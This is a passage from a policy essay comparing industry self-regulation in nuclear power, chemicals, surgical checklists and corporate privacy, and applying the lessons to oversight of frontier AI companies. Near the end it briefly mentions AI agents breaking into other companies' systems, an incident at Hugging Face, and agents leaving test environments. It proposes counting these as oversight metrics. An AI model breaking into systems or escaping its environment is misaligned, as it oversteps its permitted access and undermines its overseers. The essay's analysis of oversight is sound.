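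King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders". From 2005, the association required members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors may have supplied information without the penalties that King and Lenox had in mind.

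Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation better than the environment. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident harmed other companies less after the programme began. If the programme caused this change, it reduced the shared risk that had led companies to create it.

### Surgery: the same checklist, two results

In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that everyone has introduced themselves and that no sponge is missing.

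In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tried a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, four of them in rich countries. Hospitals around the world soon adopted it. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. This allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, to compare operations at 101 hospitals before and after each one introduced a checklist.

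| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (not significant) |
| Source of the data | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | Administrative health records |
| Evidence that staff changed what they did | Patients who received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57% | Nearly all large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99–100% of operations |

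The simplest explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports similar doubts from Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety. One of the hospital's own staff, often an operating-room nurse, usually decided whether a team had completed the checklist. The province published the results, so a hospital that admitted to 80% would have looked worse than one that overstated its compliance. In the eight-hospital study, by contrast, researchers tracked six safety measures, and even after training, 43% of patients did not receive all of them.

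The two groups also introduced the checklist differently. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, the support of its managers and a visit from the researchers, who first told the leader where the hospital was falling short. Each hospital introduced the checklist in one to four operating rooms, where a few committed people could influence everyone. In Ontario, more than a third of the hospitals began in the same month, April 2010.

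But Urbach and colleagues' data don't fully support this explanation. Ninety-seven of the 101 hospitals had used some kind of training or special programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably because they were keener, did no better than the others. The study covered operations three to six months after each hospital introduced the checklist, so it would have missed any habits that took a year to form.

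Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since about 61% went home the same day and a fifth of the operations were on eyes. In the earlier study's four hospitals in rich countries, including one in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. The difference in complications is harder to explain, though administrative records probably miss many complications that a trained observer would notice.

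The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during the year would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues did check whether an observer's presence had made teams more careful, and found that it did not explain the results.

Urbach and colleagues' results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't prove the checklist useless. If the small drop they found was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months (0.06% of 106,370 procedures). But the results rule out anything like the halving in the first study.

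### Privacy: a profession or a paper trail?

For a long time, outside a few sectors such as health and banking, American privacy law mostly forbade "unfair or deceptive" practices, so companies could not be sure what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would object to next. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) that this uncertainty had been useful.

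For "Privacy on the Books and on the Ground" (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field. The officers said that following detailed rules was only a small part of their work. Because they couldn't predict how the Federal Trade Commission would act, they asked what customers would expect and tried to influence products early in development. New laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches helped the officers get senior managers' attention. They also learned from one another through a growing professional association, one of the ways DiMaggio and Powell thought practices spread.

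For a later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan added interviews in four European countries. Privacy officers in Germany and the United States had the most influence inside their companies, while those in France and Spain focused more on formal compliance.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman also talked to the people who design products. He reported in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) that the officers' broad idea of privacy rarely reached engineers, who tended to think of privacy as telling users what the company collects or keeping data secure. In *Industry Unbound* (2021) and other work, he described **symbolic compliance**, a form of decoupling in which companies produce policies, assessments and training sessions that appear to protect privacy but change data collection little. He adds that regulators and courts may then accept the paperwork as evidence that a company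 has obeyed the law.

Facebook's experience supports him. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required the company to have outsiders assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period ending in early 2017, although the company had learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users.

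The two accounts are compatible. Vague law may well have given privacy officers more influence with senior managers without giving them much control over engineers. Bamberger and Mulligan chose admired officers, who had reason to describe their own work favourably, so their sample shows what the role can be, not what it usually is. Waldman's interviews can't show how common symbolic compliance is either. Neither side measured whether companies collected less data after hiring a privacy officer, which would be the best test of whether the law changed their conduct.

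### Five conditions

The four cases differ in at least five ways that could explain their results.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care | Checklists in Ontario | Corporate privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate: one member's accident hurts the rest | Strong | Through reputation, and weaker over time | Weak | Weak |
| Inspection by peers | Every two years | None; outside auditors from 2005 | None; hospitals reported on themselves | Rare |
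| Credible sanctions | Shutdown, dismissal, higher premiums | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Embarrassment over a low published figure | FTC cases, hard to predict |
| Staff who own the practice | Plant staff inspect one another | Left to each company | Uncertain | Privacy officers often, engineers less so |
| Measurable accidents | Shutdowns and radiation doses | Emissions and accidents | Deaths and complications, but the province published checklist use | Data breaches, but few other harms |

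Nuclear power had all five conditions, so its success cannot show which mattered most. The oil spill commission's report gives two examples of what can happen when the government relies on self-policing alone. In 2004, the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

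### Do frontier AI companies share a fate?

Frontier AI companies share a fate to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them. But they also compete for the same customers and engineers. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so when one plant had trouble, the others had little chance to take its business. If an AI company has to withdraw a model, its rivals can sign up its customers the same week.

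The group is also harder to define in AI. Everyone who ran an American nuclear plant belonged to INPO and needed a licence from the same regulator. An AI institute could include the few leading American companies and still have no influence over a Chinese developer or a small team that publishes an open model.

A law could strengthen the shared fate by making frontier companies split a catastrophe's costs above a certain amount, much as nuclear companies do. Each would then have a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. But a careless company would pay only part of the cost of its own mistakes, so the others would need the right to inspect it.

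### Could they inspect one another?

AI companies have started to let outsiders examine them more closely. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent to INPO's inspectors, but they do not work for Anthropic's competitors. An INPO-style team would include engineers from OpenAI and Google, who could learn a great deal in two weeks about how Anthropic trains its models. Nuclear plants used a small number of well-known designs, so visiting engineers had fewer secrets to learn. The head of the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling warned that an institute like INPO could reveal oil companies' secrets to their competitors. The commission added that oil executives would need assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

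An AI institute could avoid some of this by examining only testing, monitoring and security, and by borrowing engineers for two years at a time instead of two weeks. INPO posts useful lessons for the whole industry without naming the plant involved, and AI companies could copy this quite easily. INPO also matches industry salaries, which would be expensive for an AI institute. Staff at AI companies would also need to know exactly what they could tell an inspector, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR suggests that OpenAI's staff may not know this.

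Inspectors who belong to an industry can also become too trusting. In 2011, the commission praised American aviation for letting engineers employed by manufacturers approve technical data on the regulator's behalf, and named Boeing as an example. Within eight years, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners had crashed. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure had led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem. Boeing had cited the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, but the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, and Boeing had not told pilots about key differences.

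### Who could stop an AI company?

The United States has no AI regulator like the NRC, which routinely inspects plants and can suspend their operation, although the government can sometimes pressure AI companies in other ways. California's maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for a large developer. The European Union has stronger powers over the largest models, including fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, but it could not begin using them until August 2026. An AI institute that gave a company its worst grade would therefore have no regulator to turn to that could suspend operations, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

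Insurers could supply part of the missing pressure, as they did for INPO. They would need to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and what it would cost, but so far there is little experience to base either estimate on. They could more easily start by covering smaller, more frequent losses, such as those from an agent breaking into another company's system, and charge less to developers who pass an inspection.

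Vague rules might also help if a regulator decides what they mean. Privacy officers gained influence because their companies could not predict what the FTC would do. With safety frameworks, by contrast, the company writes the vague promise and is usually the first to interpret it. If a regulator could later rule that a company's tests had been unreasonable, the company's safety staff would have a stronger argument than a phrase such as "as appropriate" gives them.

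### Do the engineers own the practice?

Frontier AI companies may be better off here than the nuclear industry was in 1979. Many of their employees already worry about the dangers of AI, and some joined because of those dangers. No government had required the ability to slow development when 1,134 people signed the July letter asking for it.

It is less clear whether such people can influence a launch. Waldman found that a company can have a committed privacy team while its product engineers treat privacy as somebody else's job, and the same may be true of safety.

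The US Navy dealt with a similar problem by separating powers. From 1915 to 1963, it lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule could choose only from designs that an independent technical authority had approved, and a third group checked that everyone complied. By 2011, the Navy had lost no submarines certified under the programme, though better technology may explain part of this. An AI company could copy the arrangement without waiting for its rivals. Managers in charge of a launch date could then choose only from ways of releasing a model that an independent group had judged safe.

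But the Navy has no competitors or shareholders, and an AI company's chief executive could overrule or dissolve the technical authority. The arrangement would be stronger if the board had to approve any such decision and outside evaluators learned of it.

### What would anyone count?

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions. They wrote that such a study "would be almost impossible" in many other industries. AI is currently one of those industries. Companies have described some serious incidents, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but outsiders can't tell how many others went unreported or how much work AI agents did without trouble.

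The most serious dangers may also give no warning signs that anyone can count. Patients die in hospitals every week, whereas a model might help someone make a biological weapon once, years after its release. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with meltdowns, so they watched for smaller failures such as emergency shutdowns. AI companies could report how often agents leave their test environments, staff switch off monitoring, and models are released before testing is finished.

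Such figures can mislead, as they did in Ontario. If a regulator published only the share of safety tests each company said it had completed, every company would soon report 100%. Counting incidents would be better, but it could penalize the most careful companies, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more problems than one that doesn't. Outside evaluators could correct for this by secretly staging incidents and checking how many each company noticed and reported.
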